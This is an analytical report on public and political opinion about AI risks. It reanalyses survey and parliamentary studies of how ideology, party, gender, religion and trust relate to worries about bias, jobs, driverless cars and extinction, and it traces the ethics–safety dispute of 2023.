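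The main weakness is that the questions asked about "technology" rather than AI. Some respondents will have been thinking of nuclear weapons when they considered the end of the human race, and of social media when they considered discrimination. The row on moral values also shows that the party gap depends on which worries are measured. Averaging worries about the environment and moral values would give a much smaller gap than the environment question alone, and asking only about moral values would suggest that Republicans are the more worried party.

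## Political values and personal traits that predict each kind of worry

Whether conservatives worry more about AI than liberals depends on the risk. In Clearer Thinking's survey, conservatives worried less about inequality and bias, but other research finds that they see more risk in AI that drives cars or diagnoses diseases. Most of this research measures one kind of worry at a time, so comparing the studies also means comparing different samples, years and questions.

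### Conservatism and AI that could injure anyone

Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, asked 400 users of Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, how risky it is to rely on AI for medical diagnosis, for driving cars and in general, and how comfortable they would be relying on it. The table gives the standardised coefficients for social conservatism, controlling for age, gender, education and income. The figure in parentheses is not statistically significant.

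| Use of AI | Perceived risk | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | +0.14 | −0.13 |
| Driverless cars | +0.22 | −0.19 |
| In general | (+0.08) | −0.15 |

Each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.05. If a person's ratings of different risks correlate at 0.5, which is a guess, the difference between two coefficients also has a standard error of about 0.05. Conservatism therefore predicts the perceived risk of driverless cars more strongly than that of AI in general (a difference of 0.14, or 2.8 standard errors). The difference of 0.06 between the coefficients for medical diagnosis and AI in general could easily be chance, even though only one of them is significant.

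Castelo and Ward suggest that liberals and conservatives differ because conservatives are more sensitive to threat and uncertainty, which matters most when a mistake would be serious. Their later experiments fit this explanation, since the two groups differed over tasks with serious consequences but not over low-stakes tasks.

By that logic, extinction ought to worry conservatives more than anything else on the list. The experiments don't test this, since Castelo and Ward deliberately studied AI built for specific tasks. But participants in the first experiment had just read two warnings, one that AI could put people out of work and one that it could develop its own goals and "manipulate or hurt humans". Those warnings were most relevant to the question about AI in general, which had the weakest link to conservatism. (The later experiments left the warnings out and still found conservatives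 more averse to AI, so the warnings didn't produce the main result.)

### How much the year and the question matter

Pew's polls give an idea of how far the date alone can move a result. In 2021, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, which is a gap of 0.40 standard deviations if concern follows a bell curve. For two groups of equal size, this is equivalent to a correlation between party and concern of:

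0.40 / √(0.40² + 4) = 0.20

By 2025, the same question produced no gap. Two studies done four years apart could therefore differ by 0.20 even if they measured the same worry, and 0.20 is nearly as large as Castelo and Ward's largest coefficient. Comparisons within one survey are much safer. A pattern across surveys is credible mainly when it has the same direction in several of them.

The link between political ideology and attitudes to AI depends on the survey question as much as on the survey date. In *Beyond the machine*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026) surveyed 1,040 people in the United Kingdom and 2,195 in Japan in November 2024. In the UK, people further to the right trusted AI more (standardised coefficient about 0.15). In Japan, ideology made no difference. The British result looks like the reverse of Castelo and Ward's finding that American conservatives trusted AI less.

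But trust is not the opposite of fear. Pickering and colleagues also asked people whether "AI scares me", and they published models of trust with and without the answer. Comparing the two models reveals how closely each trait goes with fear. When a model leaves fear out, a trait's coefficient absorbs the part of its link with trust that runs through fear:

coefficient without fear = coefficient with fear + (effect of fear on trust × link between trait and fear)

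For ideology in the UK, the published figures give:

0.080 = 0.081 + (−0.234 × link), so link = 0.004

British conservatives in this sample trusted AI more than the left did but were just as afraid of it. Each step to the right on the eleven-point left-right scale goes with only 0.004 points more fear on a seven-point scale. The standardised margin of error is about 0.06 either way, so a link as strong as the one for driverless cars is very unlikely. In the same analysis, women reported 0.59 points more fear than men.

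### Support for reducing bias and for blocking harmful content

*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) makes the comparison within one survey. In March 2024, 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans rated how important four qualities are when they choose an AI service, using a seven-point scale. The table shows how much each quality's importance rating changed with each step to the right on a seven-point ideology scale. Figures in parentheses are not statistically significant.

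| Quality of the AI service | United States | Germany | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable information | −0.05 | −0.12 | −0.06 |
| Safety, meaning that it blocks illegal, dangerous or harmful content | (−0.04) | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Reducing bias between groups | −0.11 | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| Encouraging positive social values | (0.02) | −0.13 | (−0.03) |

In both the United States and Germany, ideology divides people more over bias than over safety. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch don't test this difference, but we can estimate its statistical significance from their margins of error. If the two answers correlate at 0.5, the American difference of 0.07 is about 2.4 standard errors and the German difference of 0.06 is about 1.6. If the answers were uncorrelated, the American figure would drop to 1.7. The difference is probably real, since both samples point the same way.

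It is also smaller than the coefficients suggest. The models separately include support for the Democrats or, in Germany, the Greens, and that variable takes over part of the difference between left and right. A liberal Democrat at one end of the American scale and a non-Democrat at the other end differ by:

- bias: 6 × 0.11 + 0.05 = 0.71 points
- safety: 6 × 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.40 points

The same calculation for Germany gives 1.36 points for bias and 0.91 for safety. So the gap between left and right is about one and a half to two times as large for bias as for safety.

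Safety in this study has little to do with catastrophe. Dangerous content would include instructions for building a weapon, but also much else, and participants did not have to imagine AI escaping human control. They also rated what they want from a product rather than what they fear. A conservative who worries about dangerous content may still resent a company deciding what to block, especially since Republican politicians have long accused technology companies of moderating content unfairly. That could explain why conservatives attach slightly less importance to safety here but see more risk in Castelo and Ward's study.

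The fourth quality is the most openly value-laden. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's separate models for each country, ideology has a clear link to it in Germany (−0.13) and none in the US (0.02), yet they conclude that ideology matters more in the US. They cite a positive interaction, but this means only that the American coefficient is higher than the negative German one. American conservatives may be able to support "positive societal values" because the phrase doesn't specify whose values those are.

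### Belief that AI will cause extinction

The best-known American figures on extinction come from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS), run by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports that 47.9% of respondents in 2023 agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. The average answer sounds less alarming, at 3.86 on a seven-point scale, just below the neutral midpoint (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*). The statement that AI may harm future generations averaged 5.07.

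Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, used data from the same 1,099 adults to predict eight attitudes to AI. They name age, gender, political orientation, being religious and exposure to AI as the most consistent predictors, because each significantly predicted at least five of the eight. This is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk than it seems, because only three of the attitudes are about danger or caution. The other five cover matters such as trust in AI and concern for how people treat it, so a trait could predict five attitudes without predicting any worry. The paper's index of existential risk also averages belief in extinction with two other statements, one about human control and one about the importance of AI safety.

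Bullock and colleagues' score combines belief in extinction with three statements about harm to oneself, to people in the US and to future generations. The four items have an alpha of 0.88, which implies an average correlation of 0.65. Much of that correlation may come from the three harm statements, which share almost the same wording, so a predictor of the combined score does not necessarily predict belief in extinction.

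Still, the score shows how strongly trust goes with perceived risk. Bullock and colleagues predict support for slowing AI down and for banning some kinds of it, with and without perceived risk in the model. The calculation used for the British data therefore works here too, and it works twice, once for each policy. Both versions give the same standardised links with perceived risk, to two decimal places:

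- trust in AI technologies: −0.39
- trust in AI companies: −0.27
- confidence that governments can regulate AI: +0.14
- age: −0.12

Each figure compares people who are alike on the other traits in the model. Trust in AI is by far the strongest predictor but also the hardest to interpret. Someone who expects AI to harm future generations is unlikely to say they trust it, so distrust may be part of the worry rather than a cause of it.

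More surprisingly, people who think governments can regulate AI perceive more risk than others with the same levels of trust in companies and AI. They may find it easier to acknowledge a danger that somebody could do something about. The simple correlation between confidence in government and perceived risk is slightly negative (−0.12), because people who have confidence in governments also tend to trust companies and AI itself.

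Older people perceived less risk than younger people with the same level of trust. This seems to conflict with the Pulse surveys, in which older adults agreed more that AI could endanger humanity, but the wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. The Pulse statement also called for oversight and regulation, which older adults may be readier to endorse. YouGov found that 62% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 29% of those aged 65 and over. The age gap for AI as a cause was about as large as the gaps for asteroids and alien invasion, so young adults seem more worried about extinction of any kind.

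#### Ideology and extinction

Conservatives in the AIMS survey were more likely than liberals to support bans on advanced AI, but no more likely to support slowing it down. The bans covered AI smarter than humans, the data centres needed to train it, and sentient AI. Two of the three slowdown statements mentioned government regulation, which many conservatives dislike whatever the subject. Religion may also explain some of the pattern, since a ban on sentient AI could especially appeal to religious people. Bullock and colleagues' models don't include religion.

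Support for bans correlates at 0.64 with perceived risk, so this result suggests that conservatives may have been somewhat more worried about advanced AI in 2023. Similarly, in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 adults that May, 70% of Trump voters and 60% of Biden voters were concerned about AI's possible harm to humanity, according to Tech Newsday's *Over two-thirds of Americans wary of AI threats*.

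By 2026 the direction had reversed, at least in YouGov's poll about technology in general, where Democrats worried more than Republicans about technology ending the human race. When the results are converted in the same way as Pew's figures, being on the right correlates with worry at about +0.13 in 2023 and −0.11 in 2026. Both correlations are weak, and the reversal may be exaggerated because the two polls asked different questions. But overall concern about AI also shifted from Republicans towards Democrats after 2021.

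### Eight worries in one score

*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* covers more predictors than any of these studies. It reports a May 2024 survey of 1,330 American adults about eight worries, including a job under threat from AI, fake photos and audio meant to sway an election, scams, over-policing of certain communities and sentient robots. Fake election material worried people most, with almost 40% "extremely concerned".

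The researchers then averaged the eight worries and predicted only the average. The next table lists the results in points on the seven-point concern scale, with approximate correlations that control for the other predictors.

| Predictor | Difference in concern | Approximate correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that scientists should understand all problems before releasing more AI | +0.22 per step | +0.21 |
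| Belief that science solves problems more than it creates them | −0.17 per step | −0.16 |
| Belief that Silicon Valley should have freedom to innovate | −0.17 per step | −0.16 |
| Religiosity | +0.08 per step | +0.12 |
| Being a woman | +0.27 | +0.10 |
| Using a tool such as ChatGPT | −0.26 | −0.09 |
| Being a Republican | +0.03 | +0.01 |
| Being a Democrat | −0.01 | 0.00 |

The strongest predictor is almost a measure of worry about AI itself, so its link with concern explains little. Religiosity is more informative. Being "very religious" rather than "not at all religious" is associated with 0.48 points more concern, a larger difference than that between women and men. But four of the eight worries involve robots that are conscious or that replace a doctor, teacher or carer, and these four could account for the entire religiosity result. In Clearer Thinking's survey, religious people worried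 more than others about relationships with AI and the suffering of AI systems, but not about jobs or misinformation.

The model could understate party differences. If Democrats worried more about over-policing and Republicans worried more about sentient robots, the two differences could cancel out in the average. The model also controls for views on science and innovation, so if the parties differ in those views, it attributes part of any party difference to the views instead of to party.

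### The predictors side by side

The table below lists these results with earlier ones. The figures are approximate correlations or standardised coefficients, and a plus sign means that people higher on the trait worry more. "Within ±0.15" marks correlations that Clearer Thinking didn't report but would have if they were stronger. A dash means that none of these studies gives a separate figure. Some of the figures for bias measure how important people think it is to reduce bias.

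| Trait | Bias and inequality | Jobs and misinformation | Driverless cars and medical diagnosis | AI in general, or several worries combined | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatism | −0.11 to −0.22 | Within ±0.15 | +0.22 and +0.14 | +0.08 (US), 0.01 (UK) | Within ±0.15 |
| Being Republican, not Democrat | −0.32 (2026) | −0.20 and −0.15 (2026) | – | +0.20 (2021), 0 (2025) | +0.13 (2023), −0.11 (2026) |
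| Being a woman | +0.16 (US), +0.03 (Germany) | −0.06 (jobs) | +0.18 and +0.20 | +0.10 to +0.18 | +0.06 |
| Older age | About +0.2 (US), +0.1 (Germany) | – | About 0 | −0.12, at equal trust | Depends on the question |
| Religiosity or spirituality | Within ±0.15 | Within ±0.15 | – | +0.12 | +0.20 |
| Trust in AI | – | – | – | −0.39 | – |
| Trust in science | – | – | – | −0.16 (US), −0.02 (UK) | – |
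| Using AI, or knowing how it can help | +0.03 (US), +0.25 (Germany) | – | – | −0.09 (US), −0.37 (UK) | – |
| Willingness to take risks | – | – | – | −0.05 (UK) | – |
| Egalitarian or individualist values | – | – | – | – | – |

Conservatism is clearly linked to less concern about AI bias and inequality but more concern about self-driving cars and AI diagnosis. The strongest negative and positive links are about 0.44 apart, more than twice the shift in Pew's polls over four years. The negative link also appears in several surveys from two countries. The timing of the studies alone is therefore unlikely to explain the contrast, although the positive link rests on Castelo and Ward's experiments, which all predate ChatGPT.

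Women, by contrast, worry more than men about most AI issues, with a small exception for anxiety about jobs. In the US, women also attach more importance than men to reducing bias and blocking harmful content, by 0.53 and 0.69 points respectively. Being a woman therefore seems to predict general concern about AI.

Familiarity with AI predicts concern less clearly. People who use AI or know how it can help them worry less about it in general, yet Germans who use it more attach more importance to reducing bias and to each of the other three qualities. These results are compatible, because someone who relies on a product has reason to care about its faults even if they don't fear it.

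The catastrophe column has the weakest evidence. Its only figure for religion or spirituality comes from a survey of 403 people, half of whom rated superintelligence without reading about extinction. None of these studies uses ideology, religion, trust and knowledge together in one regression to predict belief in extinction alone. The AIMS data are public and include all of these variables except a direct measure of knowledge, so a researcher could fill much of the column without a new survey.

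### Whether it matters who is harmed

One explanation for the pattern is that how much people worry about a harm depends on their values and on who would suffer it. Biased software and rising inequality hurt groups that are already worse off, and people on the left care more about equality. Extinction would kill everyone, so people's views on equality give them no particular reason to fear it more or less. If so, ideology should predict concern about bias and inequality but not about catastrophe.

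In surveys by Clearer Thinking, by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, and by YouGov, people on the left care more about harm to disadvantaged groups, which fits the first half of the explanation well. Ideology is linked more weakly to concern about catastrophe, and in no consistent direction, as the explanation predicts.

This explanation implies that ideology should make no difference to concern about driverless cars, since they could hit anyone, but conservatives see more risk in them. Environmental damage is an even bigger problem for the explanation, because it affects everybody and yet produced the largest party gap in YouGov's 2026 poll. Counting pollution as a harm to the disadvantaged because it hurts poor people most doesn't solve the problem. Job losses, scams and most disasters also hurt poor people most, and an explanation that can count any harm this way can't predict which harms will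 divide people by ideology.

The explanation could be partly right if conservatism combines resistance to change with opposition to equality, as in a theory Castelo and Ward draw on. Resistance to change would make people warier of any new technology, including driverless cars, while opposition to equality would make them less concerned about bias. A single question about ideology mixes the two, so a coefficient near zero can hide opposing effects. If resistance to change correlated at +0.15 with a worry and opposition to equality at −0.15, a conservatism score that weighted them equally would show no correlation.

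This version accounts for cars and bias, and for the signs that conservatives were more worried about advanced AI in 2023. It explains the 2026 results less well, because people's feelings about change and equality probably hadn't shifted much in three years, whereas the party in power had changed and Trump was promoting rapid AI development.

A simpler explanation is that people may base their view of an AI risk on an older political dispute that it resembles. Travis M. suggests this for bias and inequality, and it also fits the environment, which divided Americans by party long before AI data centres became a concern. It would explain why Republicans worry more than Democrats about technology's effect on moral values. Extinction caused by AI resembles no established dispute between left and right, so its link with ideology can change when politicians take sides. This explanation fits more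 of the evidence than the others considered here, but it doesn't account for driverless cars without an added factor such as resistance to change.

An experiment could test whether political differences in concern depend on who is harmed or on positions people borrow from older disputes. Researchers could describe the same faulty hiring software to everyone, but tell half of the participants that it rejects Black applicants and the other half that it rejects people who stammer. Both groups are disadvantaged, but only race is a long-standing subject of party conflict. If liberals worry more because disadvantaged people are harmed, they should be more concerned than conservatives in both halves. If people borrow from older disputes, the gap should be much larger for race.

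## Party and ideology among officials and politicians

Converse's argument about constraint predicts that ideology will divide people who work in politics over AI more than it divides voters. A test would compare how much ideology divides each group over the same worry. For ideology to also distinguish concern about present harms from concern about catastrophic risk, it would have to divide politicians more over one than over the other.

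### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports survey answers from 524 officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. CivicPulse, a non-profit that polls elected officials, drew random samples from US counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. The paper gives no response rate, so it is hard to judge how much the officials who answered differ from those who didn't. About 57% of respondents were Republicans and 36% Democrats. The typical municipality in the sample had about 5,000 residents, so most of these officials are probably more like ordinary voters than like senators.

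Support for regulation rose in both parties, and faster among Republicans:

| Agree that government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Gap in points | 32 | 16 |

The gap halved, although the statistical test of that narrowing falls just short of significance.

Hatz and colleagues also asked what effects AI would have between 2025 and 2050, and which policies would benefit the country. Their regression codes Democrats as 0, independents as 1 and Republicans as 2, so the gap between the two parties is twice the published coefficient. It also lets the gap change between years. For audits of hiring software, this gives:

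- 2022: 2 × (−0.386) = −0.77
- 2023: 2 × (−0.386 + 0.075) = −0.62

The next table does the same for other answers, all on five-point scales. A minus sign means Republicans expect less of the harm or support the policy less.

| Type of question | Item | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | More bias and discrimination | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Expected harm | Fewer jobs | +0.07 | +0.09 |
| Expected harm | More misinformation | +0.09 | 0.00 |
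| Expected harm | War between great powers more likely | −0.02 | +0.07 |
| Policy | Audits of hiring software for bias | −0.77 | −0.62 |
| Policy | Rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair | −0.61 | −0.40 |
| Policy | Retraining for people at risk of unemployment | −0.56 | −0.47 |
| Policy | Universal basic income | −1.72 | −1.63 |
| Policy | Stricter data privacy rules | −0.37 | −0.29 |
| Policy | Ban on police use of facial recognition | −0.26 | −0.20 |

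Democratic and Republican officials expected similar harms but disagreed about what to do. The party gaps in expected harm were all well within the margin of error of about 0.2 points. Where expectations clearly differed, Republicans were more pessimistic. In 2022, they expected worse effects on quality of life (by 0.32 points) and physical health (by 0.36 points).

The result for bias is the opposite of what the claim about elites predicts. Among the public, conservatives worry less about biased AI, but Republican officials were as likely as Democratic officials to expect more bias. If the answers have a standard deviation of about one point, the correlation between party and expected bias in 2022 was between −0.11 and +0.11, which is probably weaker than the −0.16 for conservatism in Clearer Thinking's survey of ordinary Americans.

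However, officials who expect a harm may not worry about it. About a fifth of officials also answered "I don't know" to the question about bias. Hatz and colleagues counted these answers as neutral, but the gap is still zero when they treat them as missing and estimate them instead.

In 2022, the party gap was 0.16 points wider for bias audits than for the safety rules, a difference of less than one standard error. The two policies overlap, since the safety rules are also meant to ensure fairness. Retraining and basic income both address job losses, but the party gap is three times as large for basic income, and the difference between the two gaps is more than five standard errors. The party gap therefore depends more on the kind of government action a policy involves than on the harm it addresses.

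The item closest to a catastrophe is war between great powers, and the published results don't cover extinction or loss of control. Officials did rate AI's overall effect on the United States up to 2100, and the share who expected it to be negative rose from 35% to 55% between the two years. A random half first read a reminder that some children born today may still be alive in 2100, but it made no significant difference. Hatz and colleagues report these answers by year but not by party.

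### Why a policy preference is a poor measure of worry

People who are equally worried about AI can favor different responses to it. An official may also support audits because they favor oversight in general, without worrying much about AI.

Local officials' support for government regulation was only weakly related to how much harm they expected from AI. Hatz and colleagues averaged the officials' expectations of seven harms, including inequality, surveillance, bias and war. Among officials with the same party, sex, education and other traits, each extra point of support for regulation went with 0.046 points more expected harm. An official who strongly favours regulation would expect about 0.18 points more harm, on a five-point scale, than one who strongly opposes it.

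Much of the evidence that politicians are divided over AI comes from their votes and policy positions. Disagreement about the role of government could produce those divisions even if both parties were equally worried about AI.

The Niskanen Center's podcast episode *Making AI policy* describes research by Heonuk Ha, who found Democrats in Congress both more active on AI and more positive about promoting it, so activity on AI is not a reliable sign of worry.

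### How state laws became partisan

State legislators mostly follow the same pattern as local officials, with two large exceptions. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021. Only 129 (about 2%) took part, so a party gap must be at least roughly 17 points to be statistically significant.

| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
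| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: driverless vehicles | 28% | 31% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: automation of labour | 30% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: use by police | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Prefer formal government regulation to softer oversight | 67% | 38% |

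The two exceptions are police and military uses of AI. The party gaps on these are almost the same size, even though biased policing is a present harm and autonomous weapons could contribute to a catastrophe. Democrats and Republicans were already arguing about both the police and the armed forces, which fits the idea that people judge an AI risk by the older dispute it resembles.

The question also asked legislators to weigh risks against benefits. Republicans may see the same dangers in autonomous weapons as Democrats but expect more military advantage from them. That would explain why legislators divided by party over weapons even though local officials of both parties gave similar answers about war.

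Jacobson and colleagues then traced the debates over early state laws on AI:

| Law | Main issue in the debate | Requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho 2019: risk scores for defendants awaiting trial | Racial bias, then transparency | Public access to information about the tools | Unanimous |
| Illinois 2019: AI analysis of job interviews | Transparency and privacy | Notice and consent | Bipartisan |
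| Illinois 2021: amendment to the same law | Racial bias | Reports on applicants' race | Some Republicans opposed |
| Colorado 2021: insurance pricing | Discrimination | Testing and reporting by insurers | Party line |
| Colorado 2022: facial recognition | Several, including racial bias | Pause on purchases by police and schools | Bipartisan |

An Idaho bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias, and opponents called bias a speculative problem. Its Republican sponsor dropped the requirement and argued for transparency instead, and the bill passed unanimously.

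Jacobson and colleagues conclude that debates about racial equity lead to partisan voting. The cases support this, but the argument about race often came with a stricter requirement, which could also explain the votes. Idaho dropped both, and Illinois added both. Colorado's facial recognition law helps separate the two explanations, because some Republicans voted for it even though it paused purchases, which is a strong measure. But that law restricted the government, whereas the insurance law restricted businesses, and Republicans may be more willing to limit the government. Among local officials, too, the ban on police use of facial recognition had the smallest party gap of the fifteen policies.

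All these laws dealt with present harms, so they can't show whether a bill about catastrophic risk would have divided the parties less.

Research on larger numbers of state bills has the same limitation. *Investigating the politics and content of US state artificial intelligence legislation* sorts bills into consumer protection and economic development, and Jacobson and colleagues cite this line of research as evidence of partisan divisions over consumer protection. That category could include bills on privacy, bias or other issues, and it doesn't separate present harms from catastrophic risk.

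More recent accounts suggest that both parties want state AI laws but Democrats pass more of them. Brookings' *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* links Democratic control to more AI policymaking in the 2025 sessions. According to Michigan Public (2026), legislators from both parties wanted to regulate AI and rein in data centres that year. The political scientist David Primo told the broadcaster that big technology companies had "scrambled the typical ideological alignments of the left and the right".

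### Threats and opportunities in 33 parliaments

In other countries, ideology divides politicians more clearly over whether AI is a threat at all. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) uses a collection of 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A language model picked out 5,317 speeches that connected AI with work, then coded whether each described a threat, an opportunity or both. The model did not receive the speaker's party, and its choice of relevant speeches matched a human coder's in 97.8% of 538 test cases.

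The next table covers speeches that took a clear view. A speech could describe both a threat and an opportunity.

| Party family | Describe a threat to work | Describe an opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | About 90% | Under a third |
| Greens | More often than an opportunity | Less often than a threat |
| Social democrats | About as often as an opportunity | About as often as a threat |
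| Liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats and radical right | About a third | 80–86% |

Hunter (2026), in *Political Ideology, Artificial Intelligence (AI), and Labor Markets*, also found that ideology influences how concerned party members are about job losses. The study covers interviews, speeches and debates from 2016 to 2025 in OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies.

These two studies offer the strongest support for the claim that ideology divides elites more than the public. Clearer Thinking's survey reported no link between conservatism and worry about jobs, and the widest party gap over jobs in the 2026 American polls was 16 points. In parliament, the gap between the radical left and the parties of the right is more than 50 points. But comparing the radical left of a multi-party system with the average Democrat exaggerates the contrast, and most of the 33 countries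 have party systems very different from the American one.

The parliamentary results seem to conflict with the survey of local officials, who agreed across party lines about job losses. But survey respondents all answer the same question, while politicians choose what to emphasise in their speeches. A conservative who expects AI to destroy jobs can talk about national competitiveness instead, so speeches measure public positions better than private worries.

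Workers whose jobs are exposed to automation are more likely to support radical-right parties, but those parties describe AI much as mainstream conservatives do. Governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to present AI as an opportunity, after allowing for party family, country and year.

Social democrats are divided. They usually call for regulation when they describe AI as a threat, and mostly want to encourage its adoption when they describe it as an opportunity. Across all parties, 55% of the responses speakers proposed were about investment and adoption, 22% were about regulation, 21% about training and only 2% about compensation for people who lose out. So even politicians who disagree about AI's threat to work rarely argue about basic income, the policy that most divided American local officials.

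Both studies deal with work, and neither shows whether left-wing politicians also worry more about catastrophe.

### Agreement and faction in Washington

On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Trump administration had backed the ban and threatened to withhold federal money from states that restricted AI (*Regulating AI*, 2026).

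The near-unanimous vote is weak evidence about what senators fear. The bar would have covered laws on deepfakes, hiring, children's safety and catastrophic risk, so senators could oppose it for different reasons. Some also voted to remove it without really opposing it. Ted Cruz, the Republican who had championed the bar in the Senate, did so after a compromise collapsed.

Republican leaders later tried again to attach such a bar to must-pass legislation and failed. Trump then signed an executive order in which he asked for a "minimally burdensome" national framework, according to *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), a report from the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

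Individual politicians show which combinations of worries are possible, but not how common they are. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent senator, worries about both present harms and catastrophic risk. His April 2026 article in *The Wall Street Journal* joined jobs, equality and human survival in one argument. In October 2025, as Chueri and Törnberg note, he released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. In March 2026 he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic member of the House, announced a bill to halt construction of new AI data centres.

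Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, also combines concern about present harms with concern about catastrophic risk. Toscano and Stone quote him saying that AI is "against the working man, his liberty and his worth" and complaining that it will install a rich and powerful elite. In September 2025, he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems for dangers including loss of human control.

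Hawley and Sanders are far apart on most issues, yet both worry about workers, concentrated power and uncontrolled AI. Some of Hawley's main opponents on AI are in his own party's administration. David Sacks, an investor who became Trump's adviser on AI, wanted to remove "red tape" so that American companies could win. Toscano and Stone showed voters statements by Hawley and Sacks without naming the speakers, and 44% agreed with Hawley's while 35% agreed with Sacks's.

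Other Republicans accept some worries and reject others. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, but he also promised to keep American AI free of ideological bias. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 separates the two kinds of harm more sharply. It calls for removing references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's guidance on AI risk, and for testing whether advanced models could help people make biological or nuclear weapons.

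The Action Plan shows conservative politicians taking a catastrophic risk seriously while dismissing worries about bias. But the catastrophe it addresses is an attack by a foreign enemy or a terrorist, a traditional concern of the right. These politicians could accept that danger without believing that AI might escape human control.

American politicians divide most consistently over remedies for AI harms. The kind of harm matters mainly when it is already part of a party dispute, such as those over racial discrimination or policing. Loss of control over AI has no history as a party issue, and the split among Republicans between populists such as Hawley and accelerationists such as Sacks seems at least as important there as the split between the parties. This last point is based on a handful of prominent people, so it could easily be wrong about the hundreds of members of Congress who say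 little about AI.

### The same questions for elites and the public

In a study published in July 2026, more and less privileged people answered the same questions. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Participants chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, put governments or technology companies in charge, and applied nationally or internationally.

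People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation. Left-right ideology made little difference to these choices and didn't predict agreement that AI needs regulation, but people who saw AI as risky were more likely to favour both regulation and safety. Worry was therefore more closely connected to policy preference here than among the local officials, perhaps because respondents were asked about AI's overall risk to society instead of a list of specific effects.

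Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents with 6,446 others. They defined elites by high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, not by political office. The effect of a safety aim was 8.5 points weaker in the elite group, and the preference for government over company control was 8.6 points stronger.

This comparison tests whether the two groups have different average preferences. It doesn't test whether ideology divides one group more than the other, because the published results for ideology pool the two groups. Their averages could match even if ideology explained nothing in one group and a great deal in the other. Pooling the seven countries can also hide a link that is positive in some and negative in others. "Safety" in the proposals meant protection from any AI harm, so a preference for it could reflect fear of biased policing, lost jobs or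 catastrophe.

Ideology didn't predict support for regulation in this seven-country sample of the public, whereas party clearly predicted it among American local officials. Elites may be more divided than the public over remedies. But the two studies took place more than two years apart, and the study of officials measured party, while the public survey measured opinions on income equality, public ownership and the role of government.

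Even if politicians and voters answer identical questions, comparing the correlations between ideology and concern in the two groups could mislead. Politicians vary more in ideology than voters do, which strengthens the correlation even if ideology has the same effect on each person. Suppose that each step to the right lowers worry about bias by the same amount in both groups, and that the correlation among voters is −0.16. If the standard deviation of ideology is 50% larger among politicians, their correlation will be about −0.24. Researchers should therefore compare regression coefficients as well as correlations.

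Jacobson and colleagues' survey of state legislators copied many of its questions word for word from a 2023 study of the public and experts by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, so the party gap among legislators could be compared with the gap among the public. But the survey had only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. On a typical yes-or-no question, the two gaps would have to differ by roughly 18 percentage points before anyone could rule out chance.

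## The dispute between AI ethics and AI safety specialists

AI ethics specialists concentrate on present harms, and AI safety specialists on catastrophic risk. Tension between the two camps was already several years old in 2023, when two open letters turned it into a public and sometimes bitter argument about whether bias or extinction deserves more attention.

The first letter came in March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes how other researchers objected that the letter focused on speculative dangers and ignored harms the industry was already causing.

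The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction followed in May and drew similar replies. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued from the history of technology that the people who control AI are a greater danger than AI itself. In June, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about a future doomsday while AI was causing harm in the present. The same month, Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, questioned the credibility of people who invest heavily in AI and then warn about it. In October, *AI Risks* (2023), published on Schneier on Security, described factions that sometimes attacked each other in letters and essays but more often promoted their own view as if no other existed.

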